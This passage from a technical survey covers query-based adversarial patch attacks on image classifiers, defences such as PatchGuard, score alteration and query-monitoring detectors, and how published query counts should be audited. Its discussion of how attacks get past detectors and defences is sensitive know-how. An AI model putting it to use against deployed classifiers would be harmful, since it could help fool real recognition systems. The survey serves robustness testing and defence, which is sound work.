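Tao and colleagues also adapted Sparse-RS to work without scores. With 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10, the adapted version exceeded 50% success on nine of 90 class pairs, while their own method did so on 25. This is weak evidence of how Sparse-RS performs with scores, because the adapted version can't detect progress until a label changes.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues list a related 2023 attack, a universal patch against object detectors that reduced average precision, a measure of detection quality, to 23.2% within 110,000 queries. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses an evolutionary algorithm on ImageNet, but its perturbations cover the whole image.

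The known universal patches for vision transformers were made by methods other than score-only search. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) cites one made by an image-generating network, with a success rate of up to 97.1% on ViT-B/16. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, found that patch techniques developed for convolutional networks can also work on transformers, though success depends strongly on how the transformer was pre-trained. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses 50 × 50 patches at random positions against models that control robots, but makes them with gradients from a related model. None of these papers reports a query count for a score-only universal patch on an ImageNet transformer.

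The owner of a transformer would therefore have to measure it. Testing ten targets with three seeds each takes 90 million queries. Gupta and colleagues' Patch-RS runs took half a millisecond per query on a ResNet-50. At that speed, the test would take about 12.5 hours on one graphics card, but a transformer may be slower.

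## Testing defended classifiers

An owner can defend a classifier against patches by training it differently, masking the part of the image where a patch might be, altering the scores it returns, or monitoring for suspicious series of queries. Researchers have used patches to attack retrained models and models that mask, but the results below for altered scores and query monitoring come only from attacks that make faint changes to the whole image.

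### Training against faint changes

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is learning and trains it to give the right label anyway. The attacks are usually faint changes to the whole image. Williams and Li tested two ImageNet networks trained this way, using Patch-RS and CamoPatch, which builds its patches from semi-transparent circles. The table gives the accuracy left after untargeted attacks with 40 × 40 patches and 10,000 queries, as a percentage of the photographs that each network first classified correctly:

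| Network | Training | CamoPatch | Patch-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 10.0% | 15.9% |
| AT-ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 6.0% | 12.0% |
| AT-WideResNet-50-2 | Adversarial | 13.0% | 14.4% |

Both attacks fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 more often than the ordinary one. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate without an attack, correctly labeling 64.0% of all photographs compared with 76.1%. Under CamoPatch, it therefore correctly labeled only about 3.8% of all photographs, half the ordinary network's 7.6%.

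The WideResNet resisted the attack better, and because both trained networks had the same kind of training, Williams and Li conclude that its architecture is more robust. They didn't attack a WideResNet without that training, so it is unclear whether the training helped at all.

Adversarial training mainly protects against the kind of change it uses. A network can learn to ignore small changes across the whole image without learning to ignore a large change in one place, such as a patch. Suppose the training moves every colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. On a 224 × 224 image with values scaled from 0 to 1, the whole change has a Euclidean length of at most about 6. A 40 × 40 patch whose values typically differ from the photograph by 0.5 has a length of about 35, so the patched image is nearly six times as far from the original as any image used in the training.

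The distances that Williams and Li report fit this explanation. CamoPatch's successful patches differed from the photograph by 0.15 on the trained ResNet-50 and by 0.08 on the ordinary one. The training also seems to have helped against Adv-watermark's semi-transparent logos, under which the trained network kept 44% accuracy and the ordinary one 35%. The training made subtle patches harder to find, but it gives little protection against an attacker who may use any colour.

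### Training against patches

Rao and colleagues trained small networks on patches instead. Half of each training batch consisted of clean images, and the other half carried 8 × 8 patches that a short gradient attack had fitted to the current network. They then attacked the finished networks with patches that could move. The table gives the robust error:

| Patches used in training | CIFAR-10 | German traffic signs |
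|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.8% |
| Random colours | 99.9% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial, always in the same place | 85.1% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial, in random places | 63.3% | 16.4% |
| Adversarial, moved to better places | 45.1% | 10.6% |

Training on patches of random colours hardly protected the network on CIFAR-10, so it has to train on patches designed to fool it. These patches also have to appear in different places. On traffic signs, training on adversarial patches that stayed in one corner gave less protection than training on patches of random colours.

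This training did not reduce accuracy on clean images. When training moved the patches to more effective locations, clean test error fell from 9.7% to 8.8% on CIFAR-10 and stayed at 2.7% on traffic signs. Rao and colleagues suggest that patched images differ so much from clean ones that learning to classify them doesn't interfere with classifying clean images. The training also helped against universal patches, lowering robust error on CIFAR-10 from 74.8% to 9.1% for one target class.

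Moving the patches during training may not be worth the forward passes it uses. When each training attack was limited to 50 forward passes, random placement gave a robust error of 35.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.5% when all four directions were tried at every step. Random placement had no such advantage on traffic signs.

A weak attack would make these networks look much safer than they are. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with random placement, robust error was 18.1% when the attack took 100 gradient steps and 57.2% when it took 1,000. A search that uses only confidence scores could be just as misleading if it makes too few queries.

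Patches could fool the ordinary network from almost any position, but they could fool the networks trained against patches from only a few. A search that uses only confidence scores would probably depend more on finding the right position when attacking these patch-trained networks. However, all these attacks used gradients on small images, so they don't show how many queries Patch-RS would need against a patch-trained ImageNet network.

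### PatchGuard: limiting how far a patch can reach

A convolutional network computes a grid of features, each from one region of the image called its receptive field, and averages them to choose a label. In a ResNet-50 the receptive field is 483 pixels wide, larger than the whole image, so a small patch can influence most of the features. Averaging makes this worse, because a few very large values can outweigh all the others. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) attacked a ResNet-50 using gradients and patches covering 3% of the image, and the network misclassified 99.9% of ImageNet photographs.

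PatchGuard is a defence that addresses both weaknesses. For ImageNet it uses BagNet-17, a variant of ResNet-50 with receptive fields of 17 × 17 pixels, spaced 8 pixels apart. This gives a grid of 26 × 26 features. In each direction, a patch with sides of p pixels can reach at most

(p + 17 − 1) / 8

features, rounded up. For a 40 × 40 patch this is exactly 7, so the patch can alter at most 49 of the 676 features.

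Every feature supplies some evidence for each label. PatchGuard sets negative evidence to zero, finds the 7 × 7 window with the most evidence for each label, and leaves that window out of the label's total. It then chooses the label with the highest remaining total. PatchGuard will probably mask a patch that produces strong evidence for a wrong label, while a patch that produces only weak evidence may not change the result.

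This makes it possible to prove that no patch of a given size can change the label of a particular photograph. The proof considers every window that the patch might affect:

- For a wrong label, the patch can add any amount of evidence inside its window. PatchGuard then removes a window containing at least that much, so the label's total can't exceed the evidence it already had outside the patch's window.
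- For the correct label, the patch can erase all the evidence in its window. PatchGuard then removes the strongest window that is left.

Suppose the correct label has 900 units of evidence, with 150 in the patch's window and 130 in the strongest remaining window. The label keeps at least 620 units even if it loses the evidence in both windows. If every wrong label has less than 620 units outside the patch's window, no patch there can cause a misclassification. PatchGuard certifies the photograph if this comparison holds for all 400 possible windows. The certificate applies to any patch colours, any search method and any number of queries.

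Xiang and colleagues report clean and certified accuracy as percentages of all ImageNet photographs. Dividing the second by the first gives a figure comparable with the attack results above:

| Largest patch | Mask, in features | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified share of correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the image | 5 × 5 | 55.1% | 32.3% | 59% |
| 2% | 6 × 6 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 48% |
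| 3% | 7 × 7 | 54.1% | 19.7% | 36% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 8 × 8 | 53.5% | 14.2% | 27% |

Certified accuracy is a minimum. Some photographs without a certificate may also survive every patch.

### Two results that conflict

Williams and Li also used 40 × 40 patches to attack a network defended by PatchGuard, a certified defence. They report that accuracy fell to 3.2% under CamoPatch and 5.8% under Patch-RS, the lowest figure in their comparison for each attack. On these figures, PatchGuard did worse than no defence.

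These figures can't be right for a BagNet-17 with a 7 × 7 mask. A square covering 3% of the image is just under 39 pixels wide and needs the same mask as a 40 × 40 patch, so the certificate for 3% covers both. About 360 of 1,000 correctly classified photographs, give or take about 30 for sampling variation, should therefore have been immune, but only 32 survived CamoPatch.

Both results can hold if Williams and Li used a smaller mask. The main text of their paper doesn't give the mask size, but it lists a clean accuracy of 55.1%, the same figure Xiang and colleagues report with the 5 × 5 mask for 1% patches. A 40 × 40 patch can alter 49 features, and a 5 × 5 mask removes only 25 of them, leaving 24 that could supply very strong evidence for a wrong label. The certificate would then not apply, and the 3.2% would be the result of attacking PatchGuard with a patch three times as large as its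 settings allowed.

A change of network is another possible explanation, but it is unlikely to account for the fall to 3.2% on its own. Williams and Li call their network BagNet9, a version with 9 × 9 receptive fields for which Xiang and colleagues give no ImageNet certificate. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the two versions had similar certified accuracy for 3% patches, 79.8% and 83.0%. The matching clean accuracy also suggests that "BagNet9" may be a mistake.

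Until someone settles this, the 3.2% is not good evidence that score-based search defeats a properly configured PatchGuard. An owner can avoid the problem by computing the certificates before running such a test. If the attack succeeds on even one certified photograph, the mask size, the patch size or the code is wrong.

PatchGuard's main disadvantage is its accuracy without an attack, about 54% with the 7 × 7 mask, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Princeton CITP's *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* explains that a small receptive field also limits the information available to each feature. A later defence, *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), avoids this by masking the image itself, so it works with any classifier. The paper reports 83.9% clean accuracy and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet for one square patch covering 2% of the image. The classifier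 has to process many masked copies of each image, so the owner must run it many times to answer a single query from an outsider.

### Certificates and patches in several pieces

Both certificates assume that a single mask can cover the whole patch. This isn't true of attacks that spread their pixels over the image, such as STROKE, which paints thin bars (see "Patches in several pieces: irregular shapes and strokes").

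By PatchGuard's formula, a 32 × 32 pixel square, which covers about 2% of the image, reaches at most 36 features. A horizontal bar of 24 × 2 pixels reaches up to 15. Twenty-one such bars cover about the same area as the square and could reach up to 315 features, almost half the grid, if they are far enough apart.

Xiang and colleagues discuss two ways to extend PatchGuard to several patches. The owner can treat them as one large patch, but that patch may cover most of the image if they are far apart. PatchGuard can also mask the strongest individual features instead of a window. This still limits the evidence for wrong labels, but it removes more of the evidence for the correct label, so fewer photographs get a certificate.

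Splitting a patch into several pieces doesn't automatically defeat such a defence. *DorPatch*, by He, Ma and colleagues, reports that an earlier attack with scattered stickers failed against PatchCleanser because the masks covered enough of the stickers to spoil their effect. The paper's own scattered patch did fool PatchCleanser, which certified some of the wrong labels. That attack used full access to the classifier, so the results don't show whether a score-only search could do the same. When quoting a certificate, an owner should state the patch shape it covers, and should measure attacks such as STROKE separately.

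### Altering the scores

A service can also leave the classifier unchanged and return misleading scores, which can make a random search reject good changes and keep bad ones. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) alters the top label's score in a way that keeps the label the same but falsifies its margin over the runner-up.

In their main experiments, they divide the possible margins into intervals six units long. Let b be the bottom of the interval that contains the true margin, and u the distance of the true margin above b. The service then returns one of two false margins:

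upper: b + 1.8 + 0.7u

lower: b + 1.8 − 0.3u

The choice depends on the true margin and alternates between the two formulas every 0.12 units. Here is how a random search might fare, with invented true margins:

| Proposal | True margin | Formula | Margin returned | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4.10 | Upper | 4.67 | – |
| 1 | 4.00 | Lower | 0.60 | Keep |
| 2 | 3.50 | Lower | 0.75 | Reject, although it is better |
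| 3 | 3.40 | Upper | 4.18 | Reject, although it is better |
| 4 | 5.00 | Lower | 0.30 | Keep, although it is worse |

After proposal 1, the search can make progress only if a single change moves it into the next interval or changes the label. The lower formula gives a higher result as the true margin falls, and the upper formula always gives a higher result than the lower one, so every real improvement within the interval looks like a setback.

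Fu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the attack's chance of success for a version that picks the formula at random. If the true margin starts at 6 or more and each change shifts it by less than 0.5, the attack has at most about a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, even with unlimited queries. If a change can shift the margin by up to 2, the limit rises to 1 in 4.

They tested the defence with Square Attack, making faint changes to whole ImageNet photographs with at most 2,500 queries. Besides the usual rule for accepting changes, they tried three variants meant to cope with misleading scores. The table gives the accuracy left under the usual rule, followed by the lowest accuracy under any of the four:

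| Network | No defence | Random noise | AAA-sine | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50 | 1.6% / 1.6% | 53.3% / 53.1% | 52.4% / 36.8% | 72.3% / 60.9% |
| RegNet-Y | 3.1% / 3.1% | 53.8% / 53.8% | 61.7% / 41.5% | 76.4% / 66.3% |
| MaxViT-T | 15.1% / 15.1% | 73.0% / 73.0% | 70.5% / 56.3% | 91.0% / 81.4% |

The random-noise defence alters each image slightly before the classifier sees it. This made WideResNet-50 misclassify 4.2% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. AAA-sine, an earlier defence, distorts the scores along a smooth curve.

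The lowest accuracies for Dashed Line Defense are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because they come from a poor attack, a variant that sometimes accepts a worse candidate. Even without the defence, this attack left WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, hardly less than the 60.9% with it. A better attack might reduce the defended model's accuracy much further.

None of these tests used patches. Moving a patch across a photograph or repainting a large part of the patch can change the margin by several units, so the proof's assumption of small steps fits Patch-RS poorly. A classifier's owner could run Patch-RS on the same photographs with the defence on and off. The defence never changes a label, so any patch that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one, and the comparison would show only how much harder the defence makes it to find such a patch.

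The defence makes confidence scores less reliable for honest users. With the settings above, the margin can come out as much as 1.8 too high or almost 6 too low. If the two leading labels share all the probability, two photographs with true margins of 4.10 and 4.00 should receive confidences of 98.4% and 98.2%, but the service would return 99.1% for one and 64.6% for the other. This doesn't matter to someone who needs only the label, but it would disrupt a system that sends uncertain cases to a person. Longer intervals strengthen the defence but make the distortion worse.

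### Watching for similar queries

A patch search sends the service thousands of nearly identical images. In a Patch-RS run with a 20 × 20 patch, any two queries differ in at most 800 of 50,176 pixels, even if the patch has moved. A service that stores earlier queries can check for such series and reject the queries or raise an alarm.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, by Ali, Azad and colleagues, describes three recent detectors. AdvQDet uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of numbers, and raises an alarm if the list is too close to a stored one. QPA links similar queries into a graph and looks for suspicious groups. GWAD compares the changes from one query to the next, because a search algorithm tends to produce a recognizable pattern.

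AdvQDet reports a first alarm after about three queries, and QPA reports one after 17.8 queries against Square Attack on ImageNet. Patch-RS needs a median of more than 400 queries for an untargeted patch on an undefended network, so detection this early would stop most runs. But these figures come from attacks that make faint changes to the whole image, and the pattern GWAD looks for may differ in a patch search.

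In 2026, Ali and colleagues disputed claims that such detectors give full protection against query-based attacks. They also found that detectors worked better when combined with random resizing and cropping of the input, which lowered attack success by up to 26.5%.

Monitoring can also affect honest users, who may upload several similar photographs of the same scene. When AdvQDet raises an alarm, it returns the stored prediction for the most similar earlier image, so a false alarm can produce a wrong label. Its designers did not report how often this happens. They estimate that storing 100 queries for each of a million users takes about 95 gigabytes.

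An owner can measure how quickly a detector catches a patch search without running a new attack. The owner saves the images from a Patch-RS run on the undefended classifier, feeds them to the detector in order, and notes which query triggers the first alarm. Running the detector on a sample of ordinary traffic gives the false alarm rate.

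## How to judge a reported query count

Published query counts often can't be compared directly because the experiments behind them differ. Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues argue that success rates from different papers are comparable only under the same assumptions about the attacker and the same constraints. For patches, six checks catch most of the differences. The first concerns the denominator, because an error there affects every later figure.

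### Which photographs count

Croce and colleagues write that they attacked 500 photographs, but their released program first discards those the network misclassifies. At the ResNet-50's usual accuracy of about 76%, that leaves roughly 380. The published rates are consistent with the program. If a single run had used 500 photographs, its rate would be a multiple of 0.2%, so the 75.3% reported for untargeted attacks with SignHunter's proposals would be impossible.

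In targeted attacks, the program discards only photographs that the network already gives the target label, so the network was already misclassifying about a quarter of the remaining photographs before the attack began. The targeted rates reported without a spread (63.6%, 48.6%, 99.4% and 94.8%) are all multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a set of 500 photographs. The untargeted and targeted halves of the same table therefore seem to have different denominators.

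The tables in Williams and Li also use two different denominators for accuracy (see "Patches built from circles or watermarks to be less visible"). Dividing ResNet-50's 15.92% accuracy under Patch-RS by its ordinary accuracy of 76.12% would suggest a success rate of 79.1%, but the correct rate is 84.1%.

### Whether failures enter the average

The opening chart of the Square Attack paper, by Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows the average number of queries over successful attacks only, so it can't be compared with the Patch-RS averages, which include failures. Croce and colleagues' program prints both averages at the end, but its running log only covers the successes so far, so a tester can easily copy the wrong number.

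Including failed attacks in the mean query count can change which model looks easier to fool. In the Patch-RS runs by Gupta and colleagues with 1% patches, successful attacks averaged about 880 queries on ResNet-50 and 990 on DenseNet-121, so ResNet-50 looks easier. With failures included, the means are 2,406 and 1,991, so DenseNet-121 looks easier. The second ranking is the better guide, since Patch-RS also succeeded on more photographs with DenseNet-121. The section "How patch size, attack goal and model change the number of queries" shows how to convert one mean into the other.

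### What one query includes

One iteration in a reported count can involve many queries. With universal patches, for example, each iteration passes 30 photographs through the classifier. STROKE instead counts "candidate-evaluation rounds", each of which tests one new bar on every photograph still under attack, so a round equals one query for each of those photographs.

A smaller problem is that the algorithm as printed removes fooled photographs only after each group of 25 proposals. A photograph fooled by the third proposal gets 22 more queries that its count leaves out. One of those later bars may lower the original label's probability further but lower the rival's even more, putting the original label back in first place. The algorithm would then overwrite the successful image and still record a success. A tester can catch these false successes by running every finished image through the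 classifier once more, as Croce and colleagues' program does.

A report should give both the number of submissions and the number of forward passes when a defence, such as PatchCleanser, runs the classifier many times per submission.

### Whether the area limit holds for every photograph

Patch-RS puts a square of the same size on every image. The released program rounds the side length up to a whole pixel, so a "1%" patch measures 23 × 23 pixels, or 1.05% of the image.

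STROKE adds bars until the average area they cover across the whole batch reaches 1% or 2%, then switches permanently to replacing them. Photographs on which the attack has already succeeded receive no more bars but still count toward the average, which keeps it lower. The bars on difficult photographs can therefore cover well over the limit.

Against VGG-16, with a nominal area limit of 2%, STROKE needed an average of 176 queries. At 25 queries per bar, the average photograph ended with at most about eight bars, which cover 0.8% of the image. This is below 2%, so the area limit never took effect. A photograph that needed 2,500 queries would have received 100 bars, covering up to 9.6% of its pixels. The only other limit is a cap on the number of bars, and Gupta and colleagues don't give its value. The area limit can't have taken effect on DenseNet-121 or on two adversarially trained ResNet-50s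 either. STROKE fooled both ResNet-50s on every photograph, with averages of 381 and 243 queries.

On the ordinary ResNet-50 the limit probably did apply, but late. The appendix doesn't report the area used on each photograph, although the program logs it. A minimum follows from the test in which Gupta and colleagues used 18 × 2 bars and stopped as soon as the adding stage ended:

1. With the 1% setting, 36.0% of photographs were still unfooled when the average area reached 1%.
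2. With the 2% setting, only those photographs could raise the average from 1% to 2%. They had to gain at least 1% / 0.36, or 2.8% of the image, on average.
3. Photographs that survived the whole adding stage already had at least 1% before this, so their bars covered about 3.8% or more.

This assumes that the average area, not the cap on bars, ended the adding stage. The survivors were 22 of the 500 photographs (4.4%). Replacing bars then fooled 19 of them, each with nearly twice the nominal area or more.

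STROKE uses the extra area on the photographs that are hardest to fool, so the extra area inflates its final success rate most. STROKE leads Patch-RS by six points on ResNet-50 at 2%, and doubling the area of a Patch-RS square raised success by five to nine points, so unequal area could account for much of the lead. The low query counts are more reliable. The mean on DenseNet-121 was 180 queries, so at least half the photographs must have needed 360 or fewer. By 360 queries, STROKE has placed at most 15 bars, which cover no more than 1.4% of the image.

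The remedy is to switch each photograph to the replacement stage when its own bars reach the limit. Until someone reruns STROKE this way, its success rates at "2%" aren't directly comparable with those for a 2% square.

### Who ran the baselines

STROKE's main table sets its own results beside figures that Yang and colleagues published for the other attacks. Gupta and colleagues say so openly, and also reran Patch-RS themselves. They call the two sets of results "broadly consistent", but the choice changes STROKE's lead considerably:

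| Network and nominal area | STROKE | Patch-RS, Yang and colleagues | Patch-RS, rerun | STROKE's lead, published / rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 1% | 92.8% | 88.2% | 83.3% | 4.6 / 9.5 points |
| ResNet-50, 2% | 98.4% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 4.8 / 6.0 points |
| ViT-B/16, 1% | 95.8% | 86.2% | 82.1% | 9.6 / 13.7 points |
| ViT-B/16, 2% | 95.2% | 91.8% | 94.3% | 3.4 / 0.9 points |

A rerun also needs checking. To two decimals, the new Patch-RS success rates on ResNet-50 are 83.29% and 92.43%. Neither can come from 500 photographs, even as an average over three seeds, but both fit 383 photographs, with the attack succeeding on 319 and 354 of them. The pairs of rates for ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and DenseNet-121 fit 402, 413 and 369 photographs. These totals are 74% to 83% of 500, close to the usual accuracy of such networks on photographs without a patch. Gupta and colleagues therefore most likely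 gave Croce and colleagues' program 500 photographs, and it discarded those the network misclassified before the attack.

This also affects the matched comparison in "Patches in several pieces: irregular shapes and strokes", which uses the same Patch-RS result. The rates for STROKE and IMPACT, 98.4% and 95.8%, do correspond to whole numbers of photographs out of 500. Patch-RS was probably tested on a different set, so the comparison is less closely matched than Gupta and colleagues describe. A different set could shift success rates by a few percentage points, but it is very unlikely to explain why Patch-RS needed twice as many queries as STROKE.

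### How many seeds, and what they vary

Croce and colleagues used five random seeds, Williams and Li ten, and Gupta and colleagues three, though the whole-number fits above suggest that the Patch-RS reruns used only one. Using more seeds averages out random variation in the search, but not the effect of which photographs were chosen. Croce and colleagues' program always draws its photographs with the same seed, so the ± 1.4 on their 79.5% reflects only variation in the search. The choice of about 380 photographs adds a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

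The spread between seeds can also reveal a mistake. For Patch-RS on ResNet-50, Williams and Li report a variance of 0.02 over ten runs. In squared percentage points, that is a standard deviation of 0.14 points, a tenth of what Croce and colleagues found. Using 1,000 photographs instead of 380 should have reduced the spread only to about 0.9 points. One possible cause is that the released program uses seed 0 by default, so ten runs with that setting unchanged would be nearly identical. Listing the seeds would rule this out.

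### Why the Patch-RS figures for ResNet-50 disagree

All the figures below are for untargeted Patch-RS with a stated limit of 10,000 queries. The margins are 95% margins for the choice of photographs:

| Source | Patch area | Success rate | Photographs | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croce and colleagues | 0.8% | 79.5% | About 380 | ± 4 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 1.05% | 83.3% | Probably 383 | ± 4 |
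| Yang and colleagues | 1% | 88.2% | 500 | ± 3 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 2.04% | 92.4% | Probably 383 | ± 3 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2% | 93.6% | 500 | ± 2 |
| Williams and Li | 3.2% | 84.1% | 1,000 | ± 2 |

The first five rows are fairly consistent. Success rises with area, and the five-point gap between the two 1% results is only about twice its standard error. The last row doesn't fit because its patch has over 50% more area than a 2% patch but did eight to ten points worse, far more than chance would explain.

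One possibility is that the papers used different weights. PyTorch, the software library that supplies many of these networks, offers two sets of ResNet-50 weights, with accuracies of 76.1% and 80.9%. Training for the newer set blanks out random rectangles in some photographs, which might help the network resist patches. Croce and colleagues' program loads the older set, and 383 correct out of 500 suggests that Gupta and colleagues' Patch-RS runs did too. Williams and Li list an accuracy of 76.12%, which also points to the older set, but their accuracy figures are not reliable evidence. They give 77.91% for ViT-B/16, where PyTorch's standard weights reach 81.1%, and two different accuracies for VGG-16. Some of these figures may come from other papers.

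Image preparation also varies. The released program shrinks a photograph until its shorter side is 224 pixels. PyTorch's usual recipe for these networks shrinks that side to 256 pixels and then keeps the central 224 × 224, which leaves objects 14% wider than in the released program. A 40 × 40 patch would then cover as much of the object as a 35 × 35 patch does in the released program. That is still larger than the 32 × 32 patch that reached 92.4%, so the cropping can't explain the gap by itself.

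The search settings are a more likely cause. Williams and Li say they used the original implementation with its recommended settings, but its instructions include none for untargeted 40 × 40 patches. The attack's default starting α, which sets the size of the painted squares, is 0.8, at least twice the values recommended for other patches. On a 40 × 40 patch, this delays single-pixel changes until after query 8,000 instead of 2,000. The command-line program also stops at 1,000 queries by default.

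The results on other networks are consistent with a slow or shortened search. Williams and Li report 93.2% on VGG-16, close to the 94.4% that Yang and colleagues found with a smaller patch. They report 81.0% on ViT-B/16, which is 11 to 13 points below the other laboratories' results at 2%. Gupta and colleagues needed nearly three times as many queries for successful attacks on ViT-B/16 as on ResNet-50, so wasted queries would do the most harm on ViT-B/16. This evidence is circumstantial, and settling the question would require the exact commands that Williams and Li ran.

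The released program also differs slightly from its paper. In untargeted attacks, it tests a new position every fourth query instead of every fifth. It accepts an option for changing this interval but never passes the value to the attack, so a tester who sets the option still gets the default.

For planning a test, 84.1% is best treated as an outlier. An owner can check this by running the released program on the same photographs with squares of 20, 23, 32 and 40 pixels. This would take roughly half an hour on one graphics card at the speed Gupta and colleagues measured.

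### What a digital count leaves out about a printed patch

All these counts are for attacks in which the attacker controls individual pixels in the image the classifier receives. Printing, lighting and the camera all alter a physical patch. Patch-RS uses pure red, green, blue and similar extremes. A printer can only approximate these colours, and coloured light shifts them further. If the photograph shows a scene one metre wide, a 20 × 20 patch is nine centimetres across and each of its pixels is about 4.5 millimetres. Patch-RS uses most of its queries on single-pixel changes, which slight blur can undo by mixing neighbouring pixels.

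Viewing angle and distance change the patch's size in the image. From twice as far away, a 40 × 40 patch fills only 20 × 20 pixels, and turning it 60 degrees away from the camera halves its apparent width. Patch-RS also fits the colours to one exact position in one photograph, but an attacker can't place a sticker to the nearest pixel in a photograph that someone else will take later.

The phone test that more than halved STROKE's success rate covered only part of this. Gupta and colleagues photographed whole altered images from a fixed distance with no tilt, so every bar kept its position relative to the object.

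A search can prepare for changes in viewing conditions by scoring each candidate patch on several simulated views, but every view takes a query. With ten views per candidate, a budget of 10,000 queries covers only 1,000 candidates. A physical test should therefore report its own success rate by distance, angle, lighting and camera. It should also include photographs of the same object without a patch and with a plain patch, to show how many errors come from the camera or from covering the object.

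### A model results table

The numbers below are invented, for untargeted Patch-RS with 32 × 32 patches on a ResNet-50. Each column comes from separate runs, because the search schedule depends on the budget:

| | Budget of 1,000 | Budget of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs tested / correctly classified and attacked | 653 / 500 | 653 / 500 |
| Largest area changed on any photograph | 2.04% | 2.04% |
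| Success rate, mean of five seeds | 72.0% | 92.4% |
| Lowest and highest seed | 70.8%, 73.0% | 91.6%, 93.0% |
| 95% margin for the choice of photographs | ± 4 points | ± 2 points |
| Queries with failures at full budget, mean / median | 506 / 390 | 1,576 / 410 |
| Mean queries, successes only | 314 | 883 |
| Total queries per seed | 253,000 | 788,000 |

Alongside the table, a report should state at least:

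- the exact model weights, and how the tester resized and cropped the photographs;
- the goal of the attack and, for targeted attacks, how the tester chose the labels;
- the loss, and whether the classifier returned full-precision scores;
- what counts as one query, including any batches, simulated views or masked copies;
- which baselines the tester ran, on which photographs, and which figures come from other papers;
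- the version of the code, the full command and the seeds.
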